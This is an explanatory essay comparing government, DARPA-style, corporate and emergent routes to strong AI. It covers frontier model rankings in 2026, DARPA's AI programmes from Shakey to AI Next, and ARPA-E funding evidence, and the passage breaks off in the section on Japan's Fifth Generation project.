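# Could a government programme build strong AI before private companies do, or before it emerges on its own?

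## What is being compared

Strong artificial intelligence, or strong AI, is a system that matches or exceeds people across the whole range of cognitive tasks. Many writers call it artificial general intelligence (AGI). The debate mostly concerns three routes to it. A government could pay for the research, as the United States does through its Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Private companies could build it with money from investors and customers. Or it could emerge from a large system, such as the internet and the programs that run on it, without anyone intending to build it.

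As of the end of 2026, private companies build the strongest publicly known AI systems. But the US government built the first atomic bomb and paid for the network that grew into the internet, which gives some reason to expect states to lead in AI too. A state might overtake the companies, take them over, or only supply what they build on. The answer depends largely on what counts as building strong AI first and what counts as a government programme.

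### Strong AI and how to recognise it

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" in a different sense, for the claim that a suitably programmed computer would have a mind and understand things as people do. In his best-known argument against that claim, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese questions by following a rulebook. He gives good answers but does not understand them or the questions. The comparison of routes does not depend on whether Searle was right, because a system that did every cognitive task as well as people do would be strong AI in the sense used here even if it understood no more than the man in the room.

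"The whole range of cognitive tasks" is hard to check directly. A rough test is to give the system work that employers assign to competent staff in many different desk jobs, along with the instructions and files a new colleague would get. It passes if the employers would accept its work as readily as a colleague's, in bookkeeping as well as in mathematics.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, has run a small test of this kind. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six leading models on real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for an employee. The six included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models in Epoch's general ranking. One employer is too small a sample to show that a system can do the whole range of ordinary work, but one kind of work it cannot do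 is enough to refute that claim. A defender of the models could object that Epoch employs skilled researchers and that most people would fail its standard too. The objection has some force, since "matches people" could mean the average person or the practised professional. The professional is the more useful yardstick for a question about who builds strong AI first, because an employer who wants a job done compares the system with someone who can do it.

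People disagree most openly about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026), the company presented it as the beginning of the "AGI era", and the newsletter Latent Space reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said AGI is here. The best evidence for his claim comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a player must work out what to do in unfamiliar environments. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, as saying that Astra used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. He regards this as effectively matching human performance on the test.

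Astra's score depends on the software around the model. It scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with an adapter for the provider's own, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026). The article also notes that OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, a test built from economically valuable work, although OpenAI defines AGI in terms of such work. Astra's abilities are also uneven. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives it a record 170 on Epoch's mathematics scale but 164 on software engineering, where an older Anthropic model scored 167. The blogger Zvi reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who writes about AI, calls the newer Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", meaning that its abilities are similarly uneven.

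The disagreement is partly about how to define AGI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes it as a level at which automated systems outperform humans on *most* tasks. Brockman has an arguable case under that definition, but not under the stricter one used here, by which strong AI has yet to be built.

### The three routes

A DARPA-style programme is state funding run by temporary programme managers, who pay outside teams for a fixed term towards a stated technical goal. The programme manager designs the programme, picks its teams, and can redirect or end their funding. Suppose a manager with four years and a fixed budget asks six university and company teams for a system that can learn any office job from a week's instruction, tests their attempts every year, and stops paying the weakest. That is a DARPA-style programme whichever agency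 or country pays for it. Other things that a state can do about AI often go under the same name of "government AI":

| Arrangement | What the state does | Who does the research |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA-style programme | Sets a technical goal and pays outside teams for a fixed term | Universities and companies that remain independent |
| National project | Pools the country's researchers and computing power in one effort, as the Manhattan Project did for the atomic bomb | Researchers under a single direction |
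| Government laboratory | Maintains a standing institution with its own equipment | The laboratory's long-term staff |
| Nationalisation | Takes ownership of an existing company | Mostly the people who worked there before |
| Public purchasing | Buys a finished product or service | The seller, usually before the state places its order |

The differences matter when someone claims that "government" would win or lose. A state could take the lead immediately by nationalising the leading company, but this wouldn't show that government research is fast, because the company would already have done the work. A Manhattan Project for AI would combine rival teams into one organisation, whereas a DARPA programme manager pays them to compete, so the success of one arrangement is weak evidence about the other.

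A frontier company is a private firm that trains the most capable AI models of its day. Such a firm can also work for the state, which makes the two routes easy to confuse because the same engineers may do both kinds of work. The routes differ in who chooses the goal and who loses money if the work fails. When a defence ministry buys access to a model that OpenAI has already trained, OpenAI chose the goal and took the financial risk, and the ministry is a customer. If a programme manager instead paid OpenAI to reach a target the manager had set, that work would belong to the DARPA-style route.

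Emergence happens when a system of many interacting parts gains an ability that no part has and nobody designed into it. For example, an ant colony finds a short path to food although no ant knows the layout of the ground. Strong AI would emerge if a whole intelligence came about in this way, for instance from millions of programs that buy services from and pass work to one another.

AI researchers also use "emergence" for something smaller, an unplanned ability in a model that a company trained on purpose. In launch material that Zvi quotes, Anthropic claims that Fable 5.2 has become much better at controlling robots, even on tasks Anthropic never explicitly trained it for. Nobody may have planned that skill, but Anthropic designed the training, paid for it and released the result, so the skill counts as a product of the company route. The same would be true if a company finished training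 a model and was surprised to find that it had built strong AI. Emergence is a separate route only where no team was trying to build the intelligence that appears.

### Compute, training and capital expenditure

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training adjusts those numbers. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer's software shows the model enormous amounts of text, has it predict each next piece, and adjusts the parameters slightly when a prediction is poor. In the next stage, post-training, the developer has the model attempt tasks and strengthens whatever led to good results. Reasoning models, which AI companies introduced in late 2024, learned in post-training to work through a problem at length before answering.

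Compute is the computing power that all this uses. Researchers count training compute in FLOP, single arithmetic operations, and a common rule of thumb puts the cost of pretraining at about six operations per parameter for each piece of text:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × pieces of text

Training a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion pieces of text would therefore take about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One chip performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 475 years to do this. Ten thousand such chips, working together without loss, would need about 17 days, which is why access to chips affects speed so directly. Developers also need compute for the many experiments that precede a large training run, and to run the finished model for users.

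Capital expenditure is a company's spending on lasting assets, here chiefly data centres and the chips inside them, not salaries or electricity. This spending has to come well before training, so even a newcomer with plenty of money has to wait for buildings, power and deliveries. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the AI computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. They place 72% of the compute delivered since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China.

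More compute does not improve a model at any fixed rate. In late 2026 OpenAI published figures for how well its successive models predict text after pretraining alone. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi points out that the figures hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that this pattern is partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI concedes that it measured on a small amount of text. If Zvi is right, better methods produced several years of OpenAI's progress, and a state could in principle pay for methods without matching a company's data centres.

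### Three meanings of "faster"

The claim that one route is faster than another can answer any of three questions.

- *Equal start:* if every route began today with the same people, knowledge, money and compute, which would take the least time?
- *First arrival:* given the positions that everyone actually holds, which route will get there first?
- *Added route:* if a society opens another route beside those it already has, does strong AI arrive sooner for everyone?

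A government programme could build strong AI faster than a company and still finish later, if the company had a head start. Suppose a company needs eight years to build it from scratch and a government programme needs six. If both started today, the programme would finish two years earlier. But if the company began five years ago and the programme begins today, the company will finish in three years, when the programme is halfway through.

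Whether the programme was worth adding is still an open question. If it publishes a training method in its first year that saves the company six months, strong AI arrives in two and a half years instead of three, even if the programme never finishes its own system. But if it hires away the company's best researchers and sets the company back by a year, strong AI arrives in four years, later than if the government had done nothing. An added programme helps only if, with both efforts running, the first to finish does so earlier than the company would have alone.

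Arguments about one question often use evidence about another. The companies' present lead is evidence about who will build strong AI first, but not about who would do so from an equal start. Slow government procurement does bear on the equal-start question. That question is a poor fit for AI that emerges on its own, because a process that nobody begins has no starting date or budget to equalise.

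### Who leads at the end of 2026

Three private companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the most capable models that outsiders have been able to rank. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bogaart and colleagues put the previous best, GPT-6 Astra, at 169. Fable 5.2 also leads the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis with 65 points, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) places GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The order depends on the test, and *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology.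 Epoch AI finds strong evidence on three of four measures that progress has sped up since 2023, with reasoning models improving roughly two to three times as fast as other models.

Public rankings also lag behind what companies have built, because they leave out unreleased models. The Indian Express reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal work and learned of three models that Anthropic had trained between July and October but not released. A government that used published scores to measure how far it was behind the frontier would underestimate the gap.

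METR also concluded that AI development is accelerating at Anthropic, the frontier company it examined. The Indian Express quotes its estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributes most of the change to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Outsiders cannot check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees with many of the conclusions, but in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he writes that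 it is "hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up the research.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024) offers a simpler explanation of the same numbers in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread opened that year. Responding to METR's report, nostalgebraist looked at each company's models separately. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning training was introduced, and Anthropic's made a similar jump only in late 2025. On this reading, each company's progress sped up once, and Anthropic may have begun benefiting from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI.

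The two explanations have different consequences for a state that starts late. If much of a company's speed-up now comes from its own AI, the company with the best models pulls further ahead. In the invented case above, three years of remaining work would shrink to about nineteen months at 1.9 times the pace, while a programme without such models would still need six years. If nostalgebraist is right, the jump came from a method, and a newcomer that learned the method could make the same jump.

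## How DARPA funds research, and what its AI programmes achieved

A state that cannot match the companies' data centres might still find a better method of building AI, and DARPA is the usual model for such research. The United States founded the agency in 1958, months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite. In CSIS's *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024), Matt Turek, deputy director of DARPA's information office, says a page-and-a-half memo was enough to set it up. He says its task is to prevent strategic surprises like Sputnik and to create surprises for adversaries. Outside teams do all of DARPA's research, so its results depend on how well it picks and directs them.

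### How a programme works

Programme managers usually stay for three to five years (Cheney and Van Atta, *DARPA's Process for Creating New Programs*, 2019). Many come from universities and have never managed anything large. Joshua Elliott, a physicist who ran programmes at DARPA from 2017 to 2023, says in Statecraft's *How to Run Good DARPA Programs* that candidates pitch a programme at their interview, but nine times out of ten they end up running a modified version or a different programme. Congress lets DARPA hire technical staff outside the ordinary civil-service rules, which shortens recruitment.

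DARPA keeps its managers' terms short on purpose. A manager who will leave in four years has little time to make a mark and, unlike an official who expects to stay for thirty, no promotion to protect by avoiding an embarrassing failure. The drawback is that managers often leave before their programmes end. In 2018 Turek took over a programme on detecting manipulated images halfway through, then started its successor in 2020 and passed that on to a colleague in 2022.

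A new manager looks for something that the armed forces need and that researchers think has just become possible, and may pay for small trial projects, called seedlings, to test the main idea. To get a full programme approved, the manager must then answer a set of questions that George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977, drew up. DARPA staff call them the Heilmeier catechism. In paraphrase:

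- What is the aim, in words without jargon?
- How do people do this now, and where do they fall short?
- What is new in the approach, and why should it work?
- Who would benefit, and how much would it matter to them?
- What could go wrong?
- What will it cost?
- How long will it take?
- Which tests, halfway and at the end, will show whether it has worked?

A proposal to build strong AI would do well on some of these. In the earlier example, the aim is a system that can learn any office job from a week's instruction. Anyone can understand that aim and see why it matters, and employers could judge the final test. Cost, time and the halfway test are much harder. Nobody knows how much research is still needed, so any budget or date would be a guess. A system that can learn half the jobs might be nearly finished, or its method might be unable to go any further.

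Once DARPA's leaders approve a programme, the manager publishes a call for proposals and divides the work into technical areas. One of Elliott's programmes aimed to give software enough understanding of people to coach a small team. Elliott chose the proposals, and his office's leaders approved them. Some of the researchers built the AI agents, others contributed psychology and social science, and a single team built the virtual game world for testing. In programmes like this, everyone meets in person every six months, sometimes as many as 200 people, and working groups hold calls five times a week.

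All this contact lets the manager spot problems early. A team that misses its milestones can lose its funding partway through, whereas an ordinary research grant usually runs its full term even if the first year's results are poor. Elliott says a high fraction of whole programmes should also fail if DARPA is taking enough risk, though in his experience very few produce nothing of value.

DARPA can also avoid much of the usual paperwork. Since 1989 Congress has allowed it to use "other transactions", agreements that lie outside most federal procurement rules, so a company new to government work can negotiate much as it would with a private customer. DARPA's fastest contracting for AI came with AI Exploration, a scheme it launched in 2018 to fund small, risky ideas with awards of up to $1 million. Valerie Browning, then head of DARPA's Defense Sciences Office, says in Defense One's *Inside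 DARPA's Ambitious 'AI Next' Program* that the agency went from posting a topic to having people at work on it in 90 days or less, which she calls "fairly unprecedented in government contracting".

DARPA meant AI Exploration to show quickly whether an idea lay on the critical path, the chain of steps in which any delay holds up the whole project. If it did, DARPA could follow with a full programme. Ninety days is fast for starting a study by a few researchers, but it is little evidence of how fast a government could assemble the staff, chips and electricity for a large training run.

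The final step is to hand the result to a user. DARPA's natural customers are the armed services. Elliott counts this built-in customer, "one with very deep pockets", among the agency's main advantages, but he compares the hand-over to knocking on a thousand doors. Turek says the most efficient route is sometimes for a company to turn the research into a product and sell it to the military and other customers. The company then pays for maintenance, which the military often neglects in its budgets.

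### From an idea to the stealth fighter

Have Blue, the programme that produced the first stealth aircraft, went through all these steps. By the early 1970s American planners believed that Soviet air defences would make Soviet airspace very hard to enter. In 1974 Chuck Myers, a Pentagon official, brought Robert Moore of DARPA an idea for a combat aircraft that radar could barely detect. It would rely on its shape and coatings rather than on support planes to jam enemy radar. Moore gave the job to Ken Perko, a programme manager who had recently arrived from the Air Force and knew about low-visibility drones.

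Perko asked aircraft makers for ideas. Most proposed reducing radar reflection slightly, but DARPA wanted to reduce it by at least a factor of ten. It paid for small studies at three firms and then for three larger studies. Lockheed was not among the firms, because DARPA did not think of it as a maker of tactical aircraft. When Lockheed heard about the work, it asked to join without payment, and Heilmeier agreed. By the summer of 1975, only Lockheed and Northrop had credible designs.

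Heilmeier then refused to go on without the Air Force's backing. The Air Force saw little use for a stealthy attack aircraft, expected it to fly badly, and had other priorities, above all the fighter that became the F-16. Malcolm Currie, the Pentagon's head of research, got the Air Force chief of staff to agree to support the project if its money did not come out of existing Air Force programmes. The flight programme began in 1976, and Lockheed built the aircraft. DARPA supported the Air Force's follow-on work until 1981, and the result was the F-117A, the first operational stealth aircraft.

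Have Blue had advantages that a strong AI programme would lack. Its engineers could measure a model's radar reflection on a test range long before anyone flew the aircraft, so they knew by 1975 which designs to drop. They also had only one buyer to win over. Have Blue is also a famous success, which makes it a poor guide to the average programme. Cheney and Van Atta, who reconstructed its history as one of nine cases, warn that DARPA publicises its successes more than its failures and that they did not choose their cases at random. Several of their interviewees regarded their own programme as atypical.

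### Does the method work elsewhere?

Better evidence comes from ARPA-E, an energy research agency that the US Department of Energy set up in 2009 on DARPA's model. Its programme directors, like DARPA's programme managers, serve short terms and choose projects themselves. But ARPA-E also asks outside experts to score every full proposal, so researchers can compare the proposals the directors chose with those that scored highest.

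Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, made that comparison for proposals submitted from 2009 to 2015. Reviewers had scored most of them from 1 to 5 on likely impact, technical merit, the team's qualifications and the management plan. About half of the projects ARPA-E funded were chosen despite low scores. Directors tended to choose proposals that divided the reviewers, particularly if at least one reviewer was enthusiastic, and proposals that reviewers described as creative. On short-term measures, the low-scoring projects did as well on average as the rest.

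This suggests that a director's freedom does little harm, at least in the short term, but it doesn't show that directors have better judgement than reviewers. The scores may have been poor predictors, in which case a director could ignore them harmlessly without having any particular skill. We also can't know how the high-scoring proposals that ARPA-E rejected would have turned out. Goldstein and Kearney disclose that Kearney invests for a firm that backs some ARPA-E companies.

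Other studies compare ARPA-E's projects with projects it didn't fund. ITIF's *Projects funded by ARPA-E are five times more likely to produce* (2018) takes its headline figure from work by Anna Goldstein and Venkatesh Narayanamurti, who compared how often ARPA-E's projects and those of the Energy Department's other research programmes yielded both a patent and a scientific publication. The comparison favours ARPA-E somewhat, because the department's science office pays for basic research, which rarely leads to patents, and its technology offices pay for applied work, which leads to fewer papers. An agency that funds both kinds of research at once should get both results more often.

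Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues (2020), in *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E*, set a harder test. They followed 1,287 American clean-technology firms founded between 2005 and 2010, of which ARPA-E had funded 25 in 2010. In their statistical model, the logarithm of a firm's expected number of later patents depends on whether it won an award, and also on its age, its field, its earlier patents and its earlier venture capital. The award had a coefficient of about 0.7. Since

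e^0.7 ≈ 2

an ARPA-E firm filed successful patent applications at about twice the rate of a similar firm without an award. When the team compared only closely matched firms, the ratio lay between 1.5 and 3.2. Firms that another Energy Department office had funded in the same year showed no such advantage.

Commercial results were less impressive. The ARPA-E firms were not significantly more likely than similar firms to survive, be acquired or go public, and they did not raise significantly more venture capital. The sample included only 25 ARPA-E firms, so the estimates are imprecise. They are consistent with the firms having raised anywhere from 0.7 to 5.1 times as much venture capital as similar firms. The ARPA-E firms did do better than rejected applicants, but they had started in a stronger position, since 56% of them already had venture capital, compared with 18% of the rejected applicants.

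The patent result may mean that ARPA-E's active management led firms to invent more, or that its directors were good at spotting firms that were going to invent anyway. Goldstein and colleagues could not rule out the second explanation. Their sample of startups also leaves out more than half of the agency's first cohort, which had 60 awardees according to Physics Today's *ARPA-E can’t reach the promised land alone*.

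*Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs, Goldstein and Kearney, 2019) argues that the model suits research that serves a definite mission, in a technology at an early stage, with most of its improvement still to come, where existing funders are neglecting promising ideas. In 2010, ARPA-E looked for such neglected areas. It funded nine firms in energy storage, which accounted for 6% of all clean-technology startups, and one in solar panels, which accounted for a fifth.

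AI met all three conditions in the 1960s, when it had few other sponsors. In 2026 the last condition no longer holds for the main line of research, because private companies already spend heavily on training ever larger models. A new agency would contribute more by backing ideas those companies ignore. It might then discover the method that leads to strong AI, but it would be betting against the approach that has worked best so far.

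Copying DARPA's organisation does not guarantee success. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) singled out capable leadership, empowered programme directors and active project management, but concluded that "their presence does not ensure success". The Department of Homeland Security's own version of DARPA collapsed, and Elliott says that people who worked there blame the lack of a clear mission. Anna Goldstein, quoted by the University of Cambridge, sees no evidence that the DARPA model would work well for funding general science.

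### The first AI programmes

DARPA began funding AI research in the early 1960s, a few years after the field got its name. *DARPA's Impact on AI* (Brachman, Gunning and Burke, 2020) gives the fullest account of what that funding achieved. All three authors managed AI research at DARPA, which also supported the article, so its praise for the agency is less useful than the facts it reports.

The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider was the first head of DARPA's computing office. He wanted people and computers to think together as partners, at a time when most users handed in punched cards and waited for a printout. The office gave about $2 million in 1963 to start Project MAC at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which developed ways for many people to use one computer at once. It also paid Douglas Engelbart at the Stanford Research Institute, later SRI International. In 1968 Engelbart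 demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and word processing, and edited a document with a colleague during a video call. Xerox and Apple developed these ideas further, and companies made fortunes from personal computers. The office also paid for the network that grew into the internet.

Its attempts at machines that could think for themselves were less successful. From 1966 to 1972 SRI built Shakey, a wheeled robot that could look around a few rooms, plan a series of moves and push boxes out of the way. DARPA's long-term aim was a machine that could gather information on a battlefield, and Shakey never came close to that. Its programmers did invent A*, a widely adopted method for finding the shortest route between two points. DARPA then lost interest in the robot's hardware and ended its funding.

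The Speech Understanding Research programme had a much more precise goal. From 1971 to 1976 DARPA spent about $15 million on several competing teams. Their systems had to understand connected speech on a limited subject, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and errors in fewer than 10% of sentences. Carnegie Mellon University's Harpy system met the target in 1976, with a vocabulary of 1,011 words and errors in about 5% of sentences.

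Harpy compared the sounds it received with a ready-made network of every sentence its grammar allowed, keeping only the most promising paths as it went. This was possible because the grammar allowed so few sentences. Harpy passed DARPA's final test, but it was far slower than a human speaker and had no practical use. DARPA declined to pay for a second five-year programme. James Baker, whose statistical methods had contributed to Harpy, later founded Dragon Systems with his wife Janet, and in the 1990s their company sold dictation software to the public.

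### Strategic Computing

In 1983 DARPA began the Strategic Computing Initiative, its largest attempt to build intelligent machines, partly in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project, a state effort to build computers that could reason. DARPA spent about $1 billion on the initiative over ten years. It planned to improve chips, computer designs and AI software together, and to combine them in military machines that would show what the new technology could do.

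One of these was the Autonomous Land Vehicle, an eight-wheeled truck that was supposed to drive itself across country. Martin Marietta won the main contract, initially $10.6 million for 42 months, and university and company teams supplied the parts. A camera and a laser scanner recorded the ground ahead. One program turned their data into a model of the scene, another planned a path through it, and a third steered. In August 1987 the vehicle made its first cross-country journey using its own sensors. Over the next year it covered several kilometres at a time, avoided isolated obstacles and completed about 75% of its test runs. The truck could manage 29 km/h on rough ground, but it reached only 5 km/h when driving itself because the computers could not process images quickly and accurately enough. DARPA cancelled the project's funding in 1988.

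The Pilot's Associate was meant to be a second crew member in a fighter aircraft. It would follow the situation, suggest tactics and work out what the pilot was trying to do. Lockheed's team built it from five expert systems, programs that apply rules written down by specialists. Each worked well enough alone and could exchange data with the others, but when the team connected them, they followed separate strategies and gave the pilot conflicting advice. The engineers solved this with a shared map of plans and goals. They never found a general way for the software to reason about geometry, for example to recognise an enemy's manoeuvre and predict where it would lead. No pilot ever received the finished system.

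DARPA wound the initiative down partly because the demonstrations had fallen short of what it had promised. Jack Schwartz, a mathematician who doubted that expert systems would lead to intelligence, also cut AI funding after taking over the computing office in 1987. By the early 1990s most of the money had moved to high-performance computing. Brachman and colleagues write that DARPA pulled back from grand AI systems and concentrated on separate technologies such as vision and planning.

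In the late 1990s, DARPA developed a command system for the Army that was originally designed to include automated planning, knowledge bases, and speech and gesture control. Officers and engineers tested successive versions together and dropped the heavier AI components. The Army received a shared display in which commanders could combine information from dozens of sources. The display was valuable to them, but it owed more to Engelbart's idea of people working together through computers than to the goal of building a machine that thinks.

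### Driverless cars and Siri

DARPA returned to self-driving vehicles in 2004, this time offering a $1 million prize to any team whose vehicle could cross 142 miles of the Mojave Desert without human help. None of the 15 finalists got further than nine miles. Eighteen months later, five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course, and Stanford University's car, Stanley, won the $2 million prize. In 2007 six teams completed a course with city traffic, and the top three shared $3.5 million.

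Prizes suited this problem because the goal was easy to state and anyone could see who had reached it. Teams also put in their own time and sponsors' money, so DARPA paid far less in prizes than the work cost. But DARPA could not have got this result in the 1980s just by offering a prize. Stanley relied heavily on machine learning, and its builders could draw on another fifteen years of research on sensors, planning and robot control.

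Google was the first company to benefit. Its co-founder Larry Page watched the 2005 race and later persuaded Sebastian Thrun, who led Stanley's team, to start the company's self-driving car project, now called Waymo. Most of Thrun's early staff there had taken part in the contests. Thrun says that self-driving cars would not exist without DARPA. Peter Stone, a University of Texas professor who also competed, says more cautiously in MIT Technology Review that without DARPA the boom "probably wouldn't have happened at that scale at that time". Stone's claim is more plausible, because carmakers and other laboratories were also working on automated driving, and the contests brought talent and investors to it sooner.

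Siri, the voice assistant on Apple's phones, came from a DARPA programme that began in 2003. The programme, Personalized Assistant that Learns (PAL), was meant to produce software that would do the work of an executive assistant and get better at it by watching its user. Press accounts commonly put the cost at about $150 million. SRI's part, called CALO, involved more than 400 researchers at over 25 universities. Each year DARPA measured how much the assistant improved after a week of learning, and used the result to decide whether to continue the work. Brachman and colleagues admit that this testing was often frustrating and sometimes counterproductive, although it also led to new ideas.

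CALO could collect documents before a meeting, transcribe the discussion and draft slides, and some members of the project used it every day. But the full system never became a product. Adam Cheyer, its chief architect, had also built a lightweight toolkit for connecting programs, which SRI used as the technical basis for a new company, Siri. Apple bought the company in 2010 and put the assistant on the iPhone the following year. Cheyer credits DARPA with decades of groundwork for today's assistants. But the assistant released to the public was simple, and the learning technology that the programme was meant to develop stayed mostly in the laboratory.

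### AI Next and the language models

In 2018 DARPA announced AI Next, a five-year campaign with a budget of $2 billion, or about $400 million a year. Browning described the aim as machines that would be trusted partners rather than just tools. They would have common sense, recognise when a situation was beyond their training and learn without enormous collections of labelled examples. MIT Technology Review reported that by 2019 the campaign had launched nine major research projects, including work on more efficient chips and ways to explain a program's decisions. John Everett, a DARPA official, told the magazine that some of this work might take a decade to produce results.

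Private companies got to much of it first, using a different method. They pretrained language models on most of the text on the internet, which needed no labels. This was close to what Browning had called "the training data of the universe", which she had hoped to avoid gathering. The models could hold a conversation and answer many everyday questions that earlier programs had failed to answer.

Elliott had spent about $10–12 million over four years on software that extracted causes and effects from documents, using older language-processing methods and hand-designed networks of facts. When large language models appeared, he replaced all of it with a language model that had been given some extra training. On the first attempt, the new model worked as well as the old software, and in some cases much better. He calls the episode a technical failure on his part because he had not foreseen how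 quickly the field would move.

DARPA's work on security has had more lasting results. Turek describes open-source tools, some of which DARPA's teams developed with Google researchers, that defend AI systems against doctored inputs. A well-designed sticker can make an undefended system mistake a tank for a school bus. Companies and the military can both use these tools, which make AI systems safer to use but not more generally intelligent.

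### Why others finished what DARPA started

DARPA's successful AI work usually reached the public through someone else, and often after a long wait:

| DARPA work | Began | Later product | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engelbart's interactive computing | About 1963 | Apple's Macintosh, 1984 | About 21 |
| Speech Understanding Research | 1971 | Dragon's general dictation software, 1997 | 26 |
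| Autonomous Land Vehicle | 1984 | Waymo's public driverless taxis, 2020 | 36 |
| Personalized Assistant that Learns | 2003 | Siri on the iPhone, 2011 | 8 |

DARPA was not responsible for all of the delays, and none of these products came from its work alone. But the delays matter for the race to strong AI, because if a programme lasts four years and the technology needs twenty, somebody else has to continue the work for the other sixteen. DARPA did return to its old goals, though twelve years passed between Shakey and the land vehicle, and another sixteen between the land vehicle's cancellation and the first desert race.

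A defender of DARPA could argue that its attempts at general intelligence failed because they came too early. The land vehicle supports this. Its main difficulty was processing images, and if computing power per dollar doubled every two years, the Stanford team in 2005 could buy about 500 times as much for the same money as Martin Marietta could in 1987. Private firms did no better at the time. Many companies that sold expert systems and specialised AI computers collapsed before the end of the 1980s. If nobody could have succeeded, DARPA's failure is weak evidence about whether governments are worse at AI than companies.

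Bad timing is a weaker excuse for the Pilot's Associate. Faster computers would not have stopped five sets of hand-written rules from contradicting one another, or helped the engineers work out how to write rules for geometry. Bad timing explains even less about AI Next, which began when suitable chips were already on sale and a year after Google researchers had published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. DARPA could have funded large-scale training but mostly funded other things. In his own history of the recent advances, Turek mentions an image-recognition breakthrough in 2012, programs that generated realistic images from 2014 and then the language models, but credits none of them to a DARPA programme.

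Brachman and colleagues argue that DARPA was right all along to think that intelligence requires sight, language, reasoning and learning to work together from the start. They reason that a system made of separately built parts will not be generally intelligent. Present models support this to some extent, since a single model can read text, interpret pictures and write programs. But DARPA's teams mostly tried to combine these abilities by designing the connections between components, whereas the companies trained one large network on a great deal of data, and many of the connections formed during training.

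Whether a DARPA-style programme could have done the same depends on whether the main obstacle was finding the right idea or scaling it up. A programme manager can fund a new idea as easily as a company can, and a small team devised the transformer. It is harder for such a programme to repeat the same training at ever greater scale for many years, because that requires a long commitment to one approach and budgets that grow each time. DARPA's short terms and readiness to stop projects are useful when nobody knows which idea is right, but they are a handicap when the remaining work is to scale up a known idea.

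### What DARPA pays for now

By 2024 about 70% of DARPA's programmes made some use of AI, machine learning or autonomy, according to Turek. His office's main interest was AI that people could trust with their lives. He said that companies look for products that many customers will buy quickly and can avoid uses in which mistakes are deadly, while the military may not be able to avoid them. He also said that the Defense Department has less access than companies to the data and compute behind the most advanced systems. He doubted that enlarging existing models would be enough to reach human-level intelligence.

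DARPA adapted to the companies' lead with the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest to build systems that find and repair flaws in widely used software. DARPA chose the problem and paid the prizes, while Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI gave the competitors access to their models. The contest ended in August 2025, when a team led by Georgia Tech researchers won $4 million. Earlier that year DARPA had opened Exponentiating Mathematics, a programme to build an AI "co-author" for research mathematicians. If it lasts the usual length, it would still be running in 2026.

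Neither project aimed to train a general model to rival the companies' own. A manager who wanted to do that could use DARPA's fast contracts and competing teams, but would first need far more compute than DARPA programmes normally buy, or permission to build on a company's model.

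## State-funded AI outside DARPA, from Japan's Fifth Generation to the Genesis Mission

Outside DARPA, states have set up institutes, let researchers use a public supercomputer or subsidised companies. Several wanted to match the best AI of their day.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build computers that could reason. The ministry had helped Japanese car and memory-chip makers catch up with foreign rivals, and now it wanted Japan to lead. The announcement alarmed American officials and helped bring about Strategic Computing. Japan's government and its computer manufacturers set up a central laboratory, the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), and the manufacturers lent it staff. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the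 investment at ¥54.15 billion, then about $417 million, and the workforce at around 100 young engineers.

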